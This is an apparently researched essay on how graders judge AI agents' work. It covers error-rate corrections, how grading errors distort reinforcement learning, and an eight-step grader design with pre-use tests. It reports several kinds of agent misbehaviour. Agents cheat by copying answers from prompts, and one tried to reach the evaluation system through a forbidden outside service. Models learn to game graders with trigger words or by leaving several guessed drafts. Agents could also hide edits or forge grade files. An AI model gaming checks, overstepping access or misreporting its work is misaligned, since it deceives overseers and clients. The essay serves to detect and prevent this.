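Deliberate gaming is hard to prove. The best evidence is a written record in which the agent considers the rule before breaking it. AISI found some cases in which a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating before the model took it. But models often didn't mention the action in their reasoning, so the lack of such a record doesn't show that the agent was confused.

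Asking the agent afterwards isn't reliable either. Models in AISI's tests described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted to the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a misunderstanding. AISI therefore uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

A faulty task can also provoke cheating without excusing it. One of AISI's tasks was impossible because the evaluators had set it up incorrectly. The agent kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually tried to get into the evaluation system from an outside service, which it was not allowed to do.

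Evaluators can withhold credit without deciding what the agent intended. If the answer was in the prompt, the result doesn't show that the agent can compute it, even if the agent thought it was allowed to use the prompt. The next step depends on the cause. If the task was faulty, evaluators should repair it and rerun it for every agent. If a rule was unclear, they should state it plainly before anyone draws conclusions about honesty. If the agent broke a rule it clearly understood, they should report that as a finding about its behavior.

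### Does the user need to care?

If a user may legally use a bug fix and can check that it works, they have no reason to care whether the agent wrote it or found it online. Programmers look up existing solutions all the time, and a fix found online can work as well as one the agent writes itself.

Often, though, the client can't check the result. In the Trust Layer study, the reference showed that the values the agents had typed in were correct. A client has no such reference, since a client who already knew the answer wouldn't need the agent. The record of how the agent calculated a value may then be the client's main reason to believe the value is correct.

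Crediting an agent for work it did not do also matters because agents are used repeatedly. In a medical task about genetic variants, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.0 with a value it had copied from the prompt, although the task required it to compute the value. A client who received that result would have been satisfied. But in five repeats, the agent scored 1.0 three times and 0 twice, so the next client might have received a failing result.

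This case doesn't prove that copying makes results unreliable, and agents that compute their answers can be unreliable too. In Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 had untraceable or copied answers on only 6 of 97 tasks, but 12 of its 20 recorded passes in the repeated set were unstable. An evaluator therefore has to test provenance and reliability separately.

An artifact that the client will keep editing also needs working calculations behind its correct values. Suppose the agent typed a total into the payment schedule instead of using a formula. The original file contains no errors, but when the client changes an entry from 9,400 to 9,150, the total will be 250 too high.

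Sometimes the client wants the work itself. Suppose the client asks the agent to compare 200 payments with their invoices and mark each one "checked". If the agent writes "checked" 200 times without opening an invoice, and all the amounts happen to be right, the file will be identical to one from an agent that read every invoice, even though the agent did none of the checking the client asked for.

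## What do grading errors do to scores and to training?

False accepts and false rejects move an agent's score away from its true success rate. An evaluator who knows how often the grader makes each error can correct the score with simple arithmetic. In training, the same errors change which behavior is rewarded, and the harm depends largely on whether the agent can learn to cause them.

### Correcting a pass rate

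Suppose an agent succeeds on a share p of its tasks. The grader passes a share 1 − β of the good outcomes and a share α of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate q is:

q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α = α + (1 − α − β)p

Solving for p gives the true rate:

p = (q − α) / (1 − α − β)

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way but uses α and β for the shares of cases and non-cases that the test classifies correctly.

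If a grader with α = 0.20 and β = 0.05 passes 60% of an agent's outcomes, the true rate is (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.75, or about 53%. This grader overstates true rates below 80% and understates those above it. It also shrinks a real gap of 10 points between two agents to 7.5.

Real graders can be further off. The automatic verifier that graded 229 retail episodes passed 57% of them, although only 40% were good. It passed 39% of the bad episodes (α) and failed 17% of the good ones (β).

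The correction can also reverse a ranking:

| Agent | Observed pass rate | α | β | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 59% |
| B | 62% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 49% |

B scores two points higher than A, but its true rate is about ten points lower, because the grader is more lenient with B. If α and β were the same for both agents and added up to less than one, the agent with the higher score would always have the higher true rate. The error rates could plausibly differ when agents deliver different kinds of artifact. For example, ASCEND's first grader wrongly rejected 40% of the good shell scripts but none of the good structured job specifications.

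### What the correction requires

To estimate α and β, someone has to label a sample of outcomes as good or bad by checking the right version against the requirement in force. The sample doesn't need the same mix of good and bad outcomes as the full evaluation, but its bad outcomes should resemble the agent's usual failures. If the agent usually fails by leaving an outdated draft, a sample full of blank files will make α look too low.

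The estimates of α and β have sampling error of their own. Suppose the observed 60% comes from 500 tasks, and the evaluator estimated α from 100 bad outcomes and β from 100 good ones. A rough calculation gives these 95% intervals:

- 60% ± 4 points for the observed pass rate
- 53% ± 6 points for the true rate if α and β are known exactly
- 53% ± 8 points for the true rate if they are estimates

Even with an unlimited number of tasks, the uncertainty in α and β would leave an interval of about ± 6 points. To reduce that uncertainty, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the labeling effort between good and bad outcomes. In this example, labeling more bad outcomes would help slightly, because α is the less certain of the two rates.

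My figures above would be too rough for small samples, since they treat the estimates as normally distributed.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly for this reason, and that several alternatives treat the error rates as known.

Simulation avoids both problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected the output of a classifier that had correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. It redrew the data and both error rates 10,000 times, applied the formula each time, and took the middle 95% of the results. This still assumes the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

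An evaluator who reuses α and β for a second agent assumes that the grader has the same error rates for both agents, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. The correction also becomes unstable when 1 − α − β is small. If α and β are both 0.45, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

An alternative called PPI++ needs neither rate. In its simplest form, it takes the pass rate that people give a sample of the agent's runs, adds the grader's pass rate on the other runs, and subtracts the grader's pass rate on the sample. If people pass 50% of the sample, and the grader passes 58% of the sample and 60% of the other runs, the estimate is 52%.

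No formula can recover the defects missed by a grader that passes everything. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader reported no defects in a batch of work by transaction agents, but human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed pass rate is 100%, the pass rate corrected for grading errors is (1 − α) / (1 − α − β), which is never below 100%. Here α is the share of bad work the grader passes, and β is the share of good work it fails.

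### Rewards with constant errors

Reinforcement learning can work with distorted scores as long as better behavior still earns more. Let r be 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. If α and β are constant, the expected reward is:

α + (1 − α − β)r

A policy is how the agent currently tends to act. A policy with true success rate p receives an average reward of α + (1 − α − β)p, so a better policy receives more reward on average whenever α + β is below one. With α = 0.20 and β = 0.05, a policy that succeeds 40% of the time averages 0.50, and one that succeeds 60% of the time averages 0.65.

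Many of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Subtracting the average removes the constant α, but the errors still weaken the signal, multiplying it by 1 − α − β.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed how grading errors affect training over time. If 1 − α − β is positive, the model learns, but more slowly than with a perfect grader. At 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps but should end in the same place. If the value is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. In their experiments with a small model that writes Python code, the switch from improving to getting worse came at zero, as predicted.

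### When some artifacts are easier to pass

Grading errors can rank policies in the wrong order if α depends on what the agent produces. Suppose an honest method succeeds 40% of the time, and the grader has an α of 0.02 and a β of 0.10 on its artifacts. The method's average score is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.372. Another method never succeeds, but the grader accepts its artifacts half the time, so its average score is 0.5. Training will favor the method that never succeeds, even though α + β is below one for each kind of artifact.

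The honest method would earn more than the useless one only if it succeeded more than about 55% of the time, so the useless method is most attractive on hard tasks.

A check before training could easily miss this. If the agent uses the useless method in only 1% of runs, the overall α is about 0.03. As training makes that method more common, α rises toward 0.5, even though the grader is the same.

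Ambiguity about which artifact counts produces this kind of uneven error. For example, the agent that doesn't know the corrected payment leaves several schedules with different guesses for the grader to search. If it leaves seven, and each has an independent 10% chance of being right, it passes 52% of the time without giving the client a usable schedule. A single guess passes only 10% of the time, so training rewards the agent for leaving extra schedules.

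The agent also controls file names, timestamps and notes, so training can reinforce whichever arrangement happens to lead the grader to a favorable version.

### Experiments with random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. They grouped the model's attempts by problem and reversed all the test results in randomly chosen groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one point of the 89.0% achieved with correct rewards. The score fell by about two points at 30% and substantially at 40% or more. The intervals are wide, and the one at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

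Reversing the grades for a whole group is a relatively mild error, because the other groups still give the right comparison. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the grades for 10% of individual attempts, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% with whole-group reversals and 90.0% without errors. Only two runs used individual reversals.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found larger losses when they trained Qwen3-0.6B on school math problems and reversed individual rewards at random. They also tested a correction that replaces each reward x with (x − α) / (1 − α − β), the same formula as for pass rates.

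| α | β | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 74.3% | |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 48.4% | 56.3% |

The correction strengthens the weakened signal but can't identify which rewards are wrong. The stronger signal matters because the training also included a penalty for moving away from the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with this penalty, random errors lead to a worse final result, however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues' more optimistic prediction applies to training without the penalty.

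The losses also depend on the model. On harder math problems, with α = 0.30 and β = 0.40, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9%, while Llama-3.2-3B barely changed.

### Errors an agent can learn to cause

An agent can't exploit random grading errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors with systematic ones, which depend on what the model writes. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, a task where they could check every answer exactly.

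| Grader's error | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Random false accepts or false rejects | Slower learning, mostly with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, with a similar final result |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to nearly zero |

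The two trigger words had different effects because they led to different behavior. The model only had to add "Certainly" before its usual reasoning, but with "python" it learned to write something that looked like code and then made up the output.

When the grader accepted near misses, α rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every attempt then earned the full reward, so the reward provided little signal for training the model to be more exact. An overly loose tolerance for payment amounts could have the same effect.

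The grader's initial error rate didn't predict how much its errors hurt training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the grader accepted by allowing only those on one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial error rate α but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model toward consistently high or low answers.

Using a perfect grader at every tenth step largely prevented the early stop, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

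Language models used as graders can cause similar failures without planted errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect verifiers. In one study, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the grader accepted as correct. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### Why the results conflict

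Systematic false accepts don't always do harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 Python tasks. The original tests, about three per task, determined the rewards for one group, and about a hundred extra tests per task determined them for the other. In the main experiment, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and about half of the false accepts rewarded code that was definitely wrong. But on new tasks, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the weak tests.

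The model was already writing these wrong programs before training, and they didn't become more common during training. Apparently it never found a general way to exploit the weak tests. The result covers 400 training steps and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so a stronger model with more training might still find one.

Wrong reference answers cause a different problem, because the grader then rejects correct answers and rewards a particular wrong one. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier studies found models tolerant of such errors because some of the references labeled wrong were actually right. After removing those correct references, they found that training on wrong references made models 8–10% worse at math than training on clean data. Real annotation errors in database-query tasks lowered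 accuracy by 5–12%.

Training's apparent tolerance of grading errors may partly reflect the choice of model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a math test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

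### Are false accepts or false rejects worse?

False accepts are more dangerous than false rejects if the agent can learn to cause them, because they reward failure directly. A model can often learn to avoid false rejects while still doing the task. When Egashira and colleagues used a grader that rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both models still improved at arithmetic, after a delay.

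But false rejects can stop learning. If a grader always checks the wrong folder for one type of task, it rejects every attempt, and the agent can't learn which ones were better. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study of math training in which correcting false rejects raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

The evidence is mixed on whether random false accepts or random false rejects do more harm. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, with 1 − α − β fixed at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 without errors. El Mansouri and colleagues' results with two existing reward models suggest the opposite. Without correction, Llama-3.2-1B reached 64.0% with the first reward model (α = 0.22, β = 0.32) but only 52.5% with the second (α = 0.02, β = 0.39). The reward models may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't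 isolate the effect of false rejects.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two rates separately but concluded that their design couldn't settle the question. In their setup, if only one type of error occurred, every attempt in the group got the same reward, so the type made no difference.

None of these experiments involved a workspace full of drafts. Gupta and Joshi found no studies up to September 2026 that trained agents on long tasks and measured the effect of grading errors. The claim that confusion between versions would cause a plateau or collapse is therefore an inference from short math and coding tasks.

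### Training the grader with the agent

A fixed grader may become less accurate as the agent changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a verifier without a reference accepted 32% of wrong answers from weaker models and 83% from stronger ones, though the test was not a training experiment. One response is to improve the grader during training.

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one model writes both programs and tests. The training process runs every program against the model's tests and a set of trusted tests, then rewards the model for tests that are accurate and that separate good programs from bad ones. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) is stricter about the reward for programs, basing it only on the trusted tests. It gives a reward for a new test only if programs that do better on the trusted tests also tend to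 pass it.

The trusted tests prevent an easy form of collusion, in which the model writes tests that all its programs pass. They also limit the method to tasks that already have good tests. *EvolveCoder* (2026) repeatedly revises test cases in response to the model's programs, and reports more stable training and better results on several coding benchmarks.

Developers can also train a judge on the attacks that fooled it. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this training prevented all eight collapses caused by false accepts. However, a new search still found phrases that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

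*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that edit spreadsheets, research financial questions and serve customers. It revises the agent's and grader's instructions in alternate rounds and leaves the models' weights unchanged. The table compares the results with the better of two existing methods that revise only the agent's instructions.

| Benchmark | Agent's score at the start | Grader fixed | Grader revised | Grader's agreement at the start | Agreement after revision |
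|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 92.8 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 67.9% | 75.0% |
| tau2-bench | 80.3 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| GDPval | 47.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 68.4% | 78.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 72.6 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 71.9% | 72.8% |

The revised grader improved the agent about as much as the benchmarks' own evaluators did. When Gao and colleagues used those evaluators with the same method, the agents scored 96.0, 86.1, 54.9 and 84.7. Revising the grader while the agent stayed fixed raised agreement only to 68.8% on the finance tasks, so the agent's changing work seems to have helped the grader improve.

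Agreement here means the grader gives the better of two outputs a higher score. It doesn't determine α or β, because a grader can rank two bad reports correctly and still pass both. The evaluation included no human judgments.

Revising the grader makes an agent's progress harder to measure. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% between rounds, the agent may have improved or the new grader may be more lenient. Evaluators can separate these effects by saving the earlier outcomes and regrading them with the new grader, provided they also measure its α and β on both the earlier and later outcomes.

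## How should a grader be built so that it judges the right artifact?

A grader is more likely to judge the right artifact if it decides what was requested and which file to grade in separate, recorded steps before it assesses quality. Existing graders use most of the steps below, but the combination is untested.

### A procedure in eight steps

1. The task designer states what each deliverable is for, where it belongs and whether more than one version may be active. Anthropic advises that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. Otherwise an agent can do good work and save it where the grader never looks.
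2. The grader keeps a dated list of requirements, noting which message created each one and which message, if any, replaced it. It should finish the list before it opens the agent's files, or it may read the same feedback differently for different agents, as DRAFT-Bench's judge did.
3. When the agent finishes, it declares its submission by giving one path for each deliverable. This shows which draft the agent considers final and stops it from leaving several guesses for the grader to choose from. The grader uses the declaration to find files, not as evidence that they are right.
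4. The grader stops any programs the agent left running, copies the workspace and records a hash of every file. All later checks use this copy. Otherwise the work can change after it has been checked. In one case from *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent went through a completion check and then ran more tests, which changed the state of its work, and the final artifact failed.
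5. The grader compares the copy with the starting workspace. This shows what existed before the agent began and whether the agent changed anything it should have left alone.
6. If a deliverable isn't where it belongs, the grader searches for it under a rule that the designer declared in advance. The rule says which folders and formats to search, how many candidates to consider and whether a misplaced file can pass. The search shouldn't use the value that the grader will check later, or it may pick a lucky guess from a pile of drafts.
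7. The grader judges the content of each remaining candidate against the requirements in force.
8. If it's still unclear which file or requirement counts, the grader sends the case to a person, like the uncertain middle band in record linkage. Review comes last because it is often unnecessary. If every plausible candidate fails, the verdict is the same whichever one the agent meant.

In the invented payments example, suppose the agent declares payments_v2.csv as its submission. The procedure then runs as follows:

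| Step | What the grader finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Role and location | The client's payment program collects one schedule from payments.csv | The path is a requirement |
| 2. Requirements in force | On day two the client replaced 9,400 with 9,150 but kept the path | Expect 9,150 at payments.csv |
| 3. Declaration | The agent names payments_v2.csv | Conflict with the required path |
| 4. Freeze | The two schedules have different hashes | Keep both; ignore later edits |
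| 5. Starting state | The workspace contained no schedule | The agent created both files |
| 6. Search | The declared file is in the right folder under the wrong name | Misplaced; cannot pass |
| 7. Content | payments.csv has 9,400 and payments_v2.csv has 9,150 | Outdated; correct |
| 8. Review | The request and the files are clear | No review needed |

The result is a fail, but it is recorded as "correct content, wrong location", whereas the result of an agent that ignored the correction would be recorded as "outdated content". The simple path rule does not distinguish between the two.

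If the client had asked to keep the first draft and get the correction as a separate file, step 2 would change the path requirement and the same files would pass. If the client had written only "send me the corrected one", the grader couldn't tell whether the new file should replace the old one, and the case would go to review.

### Keeping every view on one version

A grader may find the right file but read an outdated version of it. Many graders work from text that a program extracted from a spreadsheet or PDF, and the file may have changed since then.

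In *StagedWorkspace*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) built a workspace that prevents this for agents. The system labels each piece of extracted text with the path and hash of its source file, and hashes the files again after every batch of edits. If an agent changes a cell in budget.xlsx, the hashes no longer match, so the system marks the old text as stale until it has extracted the new version. The agent can also list all differences between the current files and the starting ones, down to single spreadsheet cells.

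The team tested agents with access to the original files, the extracted text, or both. OfficeQA Pro has 133 questions, mostly about a library of roughly 697 US Treasury bulletins. The test on APEX-Agents used 452 consulting, banking and law tasks.

| Benchmark and model | Both | Original files only | Extracted text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro, GPT-5.4 | 64.7 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| OfficeQA Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 57.8 | 47.7 | 53.8 |
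| OfficeQA Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9 | 55.6 | 54.9 |
| APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8 | 43.8 | 43.1 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.4 Mini | 44.3 | 40.3 | 38.8 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.1 | 41.1 | 32.9 |

Giving agents both the original files and the extracted text raised the percentage of correct answers on OfficeQA by 8.3 to 12.1 points over the original files alone, because the agents could search the library. On APEX, it raised the average rubric score by 4.7 to 9.2 points over the extracted text alone, because agents there have to edit real files. The APEX gains over the original files alone were smaller and could be due to chance.

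In another test, on 57 file-editing tasks, letting agents see their own changes before submission raised the three APEX models' scores by 2.5 to 8.5 points.

These results don't show how much the version labels help, because every agent that could read extracted text also had the labels. No condition paired the original files with unmarked, outdated text. The experiments also tested agents, not graders. Still, a grader could easily adopt the same rule and reject any evidence whose hash doesn't match the frozen submission. Hua and colleagues also want benchmarks to specify which state they evaluate, such as accepted files, extracted records or pending edits.

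### Grading the changes

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 software tasks that grades what the agent changed. When the agent finishes, a program records the differences from the starting commit, including changes the agent hasn't committed. The program doesn't rely on the project's own Git settings, so an agent can't hide an edit by telling Git to ignore the file.

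The rubric enters the agent's container only after the agent's turn ends, so the agent can't read it. A grader model then reads the transcript, inspects the code and runs it. It also sees the test results and any changes the agent made to the tests, but it treats the results as evidence rather than as the score. The final grade comes directly from the grader's output because the agent could have forged a grade file.

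One task shows why the starting state matters. A user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organizations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, and its 267 tests passed, but the app already had this feature. A grader that only ran the new tests would have missed that the agent had added a second system for the same job.

The benchmark's grader is GPT-6 Sol. In a study of three other candidate models, each agreed with a software engineer on 85% or 86% of 293 verdicts, about as often as a second engineer did (85%). Both engineers saw the models' verdict whenever the models were unanimous, which may have raised the agreement.

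Running a grader in the agent's container is still a risk, because the agent could tamper with the grader. Shi and colleagues run some of Harbor-Index's graders in a separate sandbox to prevent this.

### Missing, misplaced, wrong or unresolved

A score of zero can mean that the agent delivered nothing, saved good work in the wrong place or delivered bad work. The failure rubric that Shi and colleagues wrote for Harbor has separate labels for these cases:

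- "Silent Deliverable" means the agent treated the task as finished without producing the artifact.
- "Wrong Output Location" means the content is correct but has the wrong path, file name or cell range.
- "Wrong Output Schema" means the content is at least partly right but in a format the grader rejects.
- Other labels, such as "Wrong Factual Answer" and "Algorithmic Bug", cover faults in the content.

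A model applied the rubric to 6,028 attempts at hard tasks and found a missing deliverable in 1.4% to 7.3% of them, depending on the agent. The team had dropped the label for misplaced files because one of two groups of human annotators never used it, so the model couldn't use it either.

Some of the "missing" files may therefore have been misplaced. The model's instructions say to apply the label if the tests report "file not found", but a misplaced file causes the same message. The instructions also say not to apply the label if the file exists elsewhere, so the two rules conflict when a file is misplaced.

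An inventory of the frozen workspace would help settle such cases. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 84,600 attempts at everyday tasks without one. It had to use the 940 attempts that failed every criterion as a stand-in for missing deliverables, although an agent could also fail every criterion by delivering a bad file. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, counts a delivery failure when a required file is missing or empty and reports quality separately. It left one run unclassified because the records for that run conflicted.

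ShellBench's judge can also mark an attempt "unresolved" when it finds that no criterion clearly fails but at least one is ambiguous. These attempts count as not passing. The judge used this verdict only 11 times, but when people checked 278 of its decisions on individual criteria, they disagreed with 28. An "unresolved" option therefore doesn't catch cases where the judge is confident and wrong.

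### Testing the grader before use

A designer can test a grader by submitting outcomes whose correct verdict is already known. For the payments task, five submissions cover the main risks:

| Test | Submission | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The starting workspace and a message claiming success | Fail |
| Old version | The first draft, with 9,400, at payments.csv | Fail |
| Deleted output | A finished workspace without payments.csv, but with the agent's notes | Fail |
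| Unintended edit | The correct schedule with one supplier listed twice | Fail |
| Valid alternative | The correct schedule with its rows in another order | Pass |

The designer should record the grader's verdict on each submission and the stated reason for it, because a grader can reject the old draft for an irrelevant reason, such as the draft's timestamp.

Researchers have run versions of all five tests, though mostly on databases and web applications. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, altered correct runs from AppWorld and from WorkArena, a benchmark of tasks in business software. Some altered runs did nothing, left out part of the work or contained a wrong value. AppWorld's grader rejected all 168 of these, and WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93. In the other nine, the field that the run left blank already had the right value, so the omission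 was harmless.

Unrequested changes were a bigger problem. In six of 48 AppWorld tasks, the grader accepted a run that repeated a change, such as sending a coworker the same payment request twice. When WorkArena's grader ran once, after the agent had submitted a form, it accepted all 36 runs that filled in an extra field. The grader detects such changes using a flag in the web page, which can disappear when submission loads a new page.

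Abrich fixed the AppWorld errors by having the grader count the new records. The revised grader rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. In the payments task, counting the rows would also catch a supplier listed twice.

Some unwanted actions leave no trace in the final result. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on digital-token transactions, planted faults in runs of 213 tasks. In one kind of fault, the agent gives another account permission to control its assets, then immediately withdraws it. A grader can detect this only from a transaction record that the agent can't edit.

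Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a form of the old-version test in *AgentProofBench*. They had two DeepSeek models write grading programs for 48 web tasks, then changed the starting data so that the same instruction required a different result. When the team submitted a result that had been correct before the change, 6 of one model's 96 programs and 5 of the other's accepted it.

One task asked the agent to assign a plot to someone without changing the plot's status. A grading program had stored the original status, "Active", instead of looking up the starting status for each run. When the starting status became "Dormant", the program rejected a run that correctly preserved it and accepted one that changed it to "Active".

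The test can also find errors that other tests miss. Another program judged all 12 of its ordinary test cases correctly but accepted an outdated result that lacked one of nine required files.

Programs that pass such tests also seem to lead to correct deliveries more often. Ning and colleagues let some of the programs decide when an agent's work was ready to deliver. Of the 33 programs that made no errors on the ordinary test cases for the changed data, 32 led to correct deliveries in both of their trials, compared with one of the 11 programs that made errors. This is an association across 22 tasks, so it doesn't prove that the grading errors caused the bad deliveries.

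Testing a grader on valid alternatives is just as important as testing it on faults. *VerifierBench* (2026) explains that bad outcomes expose a grader that accepts everything, good outcomes expose one that rejects everything, and valid variants expose one that accepts only the reference. In one of its examples, a grader rejected correct solutions because its list of permitted actions left out a harmless query.

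*VerifierBench* also evaluates the test cases by changing one of the grader's checks, which should change the verdict on at least one case. If a designer removes the check for 9,150 and the old payments draft still fails, that test case wasn't testing the amount.

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) ran such tests on a much larger scale. Some tests replaced an output with the correct output for a different scenario. After calibration, the grader rejected all 28,808 invalid outputs and accepted all 7,065 valid ones, though it could still miss other kinds of error.

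There is little evidence for files. DRAFT-Bench's testers deleted images and restored an unedited preview, but only in a few archived cases. None of the studies described here reports a test with an old draft and its correction side by side, so that test remains a proposal. Planted faults also can't be used to estimate α, because they aren't a random sample of the mistakes agents make.

### Costs and objections

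A grader that requires a strict submission format may measure formatting more than the quality of the work. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), 75% of failed runs had a format error, such as a wrong file name or a missing field. Most of those runs must have had other faults too, since 95.4% of all failed runs didn't correctly update a tool such as a calendar. The 75% figure therefore doesn't show how many runs would have passed with correct formatting.

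ShellBench asked agents to choose a restaurant and name the exact files behind the decision. In 828 of 846 attempts, the agent chose the right restaurant, but only 220 attempts (26%) passed. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name the required files. Without that requirement, 87% would have passed. The request did ask for the files, so these aren't necessarily false rejects, but a reader who saw only the 26% might conclude that agents can't choose a restaurant.

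Designers can reduce this problem by reporting packaging and content separately, as the eight-step procedure does. They can also let the agent check before submission that its declared files exist and open.

With a lenient search, each extra file the grader tries is another chance for the agent to pass by accident. Limiting the search to the file the agent declared avoids most of this risk, but the grader will then miss good work that the agent forgot to declare.

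Human review is slow. At ten minutes per attempt, reviewing 5% of ShellBench's attempts would take 705 hours. Reviewers could start with the judge's rejections, since people overturned 16 of 80 sampled fails but only 12 of 198 passes. That would find more errors per hour but miss false accepts, which can do more harm in training.

A single snapshot can't show whether an agent has maintained something properly over time. If a client wants a price list kept up to date for a month, the list may be correct on the last day after three weeks of errors. For this kind of work, the grader should take snapshots on dates the agent can't predict, or change a supplier's price and measure how long the agent takes to update the list.

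### Benchmark, training or client?

For a benchmark, every agent should face the same rules, so it is usually best to require a strict path and a declared submission. The designer can still search for misplaced files to explain failures, and should report how many attempts would have passed if location didn't matter. Unresolved cases should stay in the total under their own label. People can review a random sample along with the uncertain cases, which also helps estimate α and β.

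A training reward needs stricter rules because the agent can learn to exploit any leniency. A misplaced file should get no reward if the instructions clearly said where to save it, since rewarding it would teach the agent to scatter files. If a case is unresolved because the task was unclear, the developer should leave it out of training. If the agent caused the confusion, for example by declaring two final versions, the attempt should score zero. Otherwise the agent could learn to avoid failure by leaving a confusing workspace.

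A client wants usable work, not a fair comparison between agents, so the grader can search widely and refer unclear cases to a person. Someone can then fix a misplaced file. In the payments example, they can move the corrected schedule to payments.csv and rerun the check. The client should accept the work only after that second check.
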